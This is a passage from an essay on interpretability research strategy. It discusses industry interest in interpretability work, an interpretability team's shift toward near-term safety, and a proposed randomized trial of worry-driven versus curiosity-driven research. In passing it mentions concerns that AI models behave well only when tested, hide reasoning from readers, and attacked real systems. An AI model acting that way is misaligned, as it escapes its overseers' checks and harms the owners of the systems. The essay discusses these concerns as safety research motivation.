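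These discoveries may also help companies build more powerful AI. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. He may want it for safety, better products or both.

Lindsey's team, which Nanda and colleagues had trusted to explore more freely, has moved closer to the pragmatists. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's newest models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading it. The company also needs to find out why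 its models attacked real systems. The team still does some basic science, but these worries now determine much of what it studies.

### Worry to choose the problem, curiosity to investigate it

Researchers could decide which problem to study and when to stop based on their worries, and follow their curiosity in between. This proposal is consistent with the evidence, but nobody has tested it.

A researcher who fears that models behave well only during tests could study how a model recognises a test. For a few weeks she could pursue whatever seemed strangest about it, without having to justify each experiment. She would agree in advance to stop if she had learned nothing useful by a certain date, or if her findings proved more useful for making models powerful than for making them safe. Someone outside the project should help her decide whether to stop, because a person absorbed in a fascinating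 problem is badly placed to judge that alone.

This could go wrong if frightened people choose badly, for example by picking the danger everyone is talking about or dropping a slow but promising idea because they feel there is no time. Ngo thinks that choosing well itself takes deep curiosity about what good strategy is and how it works. The reader who blamed curiosity for the current mess doubted that somebody driven mainly by curiosity could be strategic enough. If that reader is right, giving the two jobs to different people may work better than expecting one person to switch between them.

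A training programme such as MATS could test the arrangement by letting half of its teams, chosen at random, work on whatever interested them. The other half would choose from a list of worrying problems and have an outside check every two weeks. A few years later, judges who didn't know which group each team had been in could compare the research. They could say which results were correct and which other people had used, but probably not which had made a catastrophe less likely.
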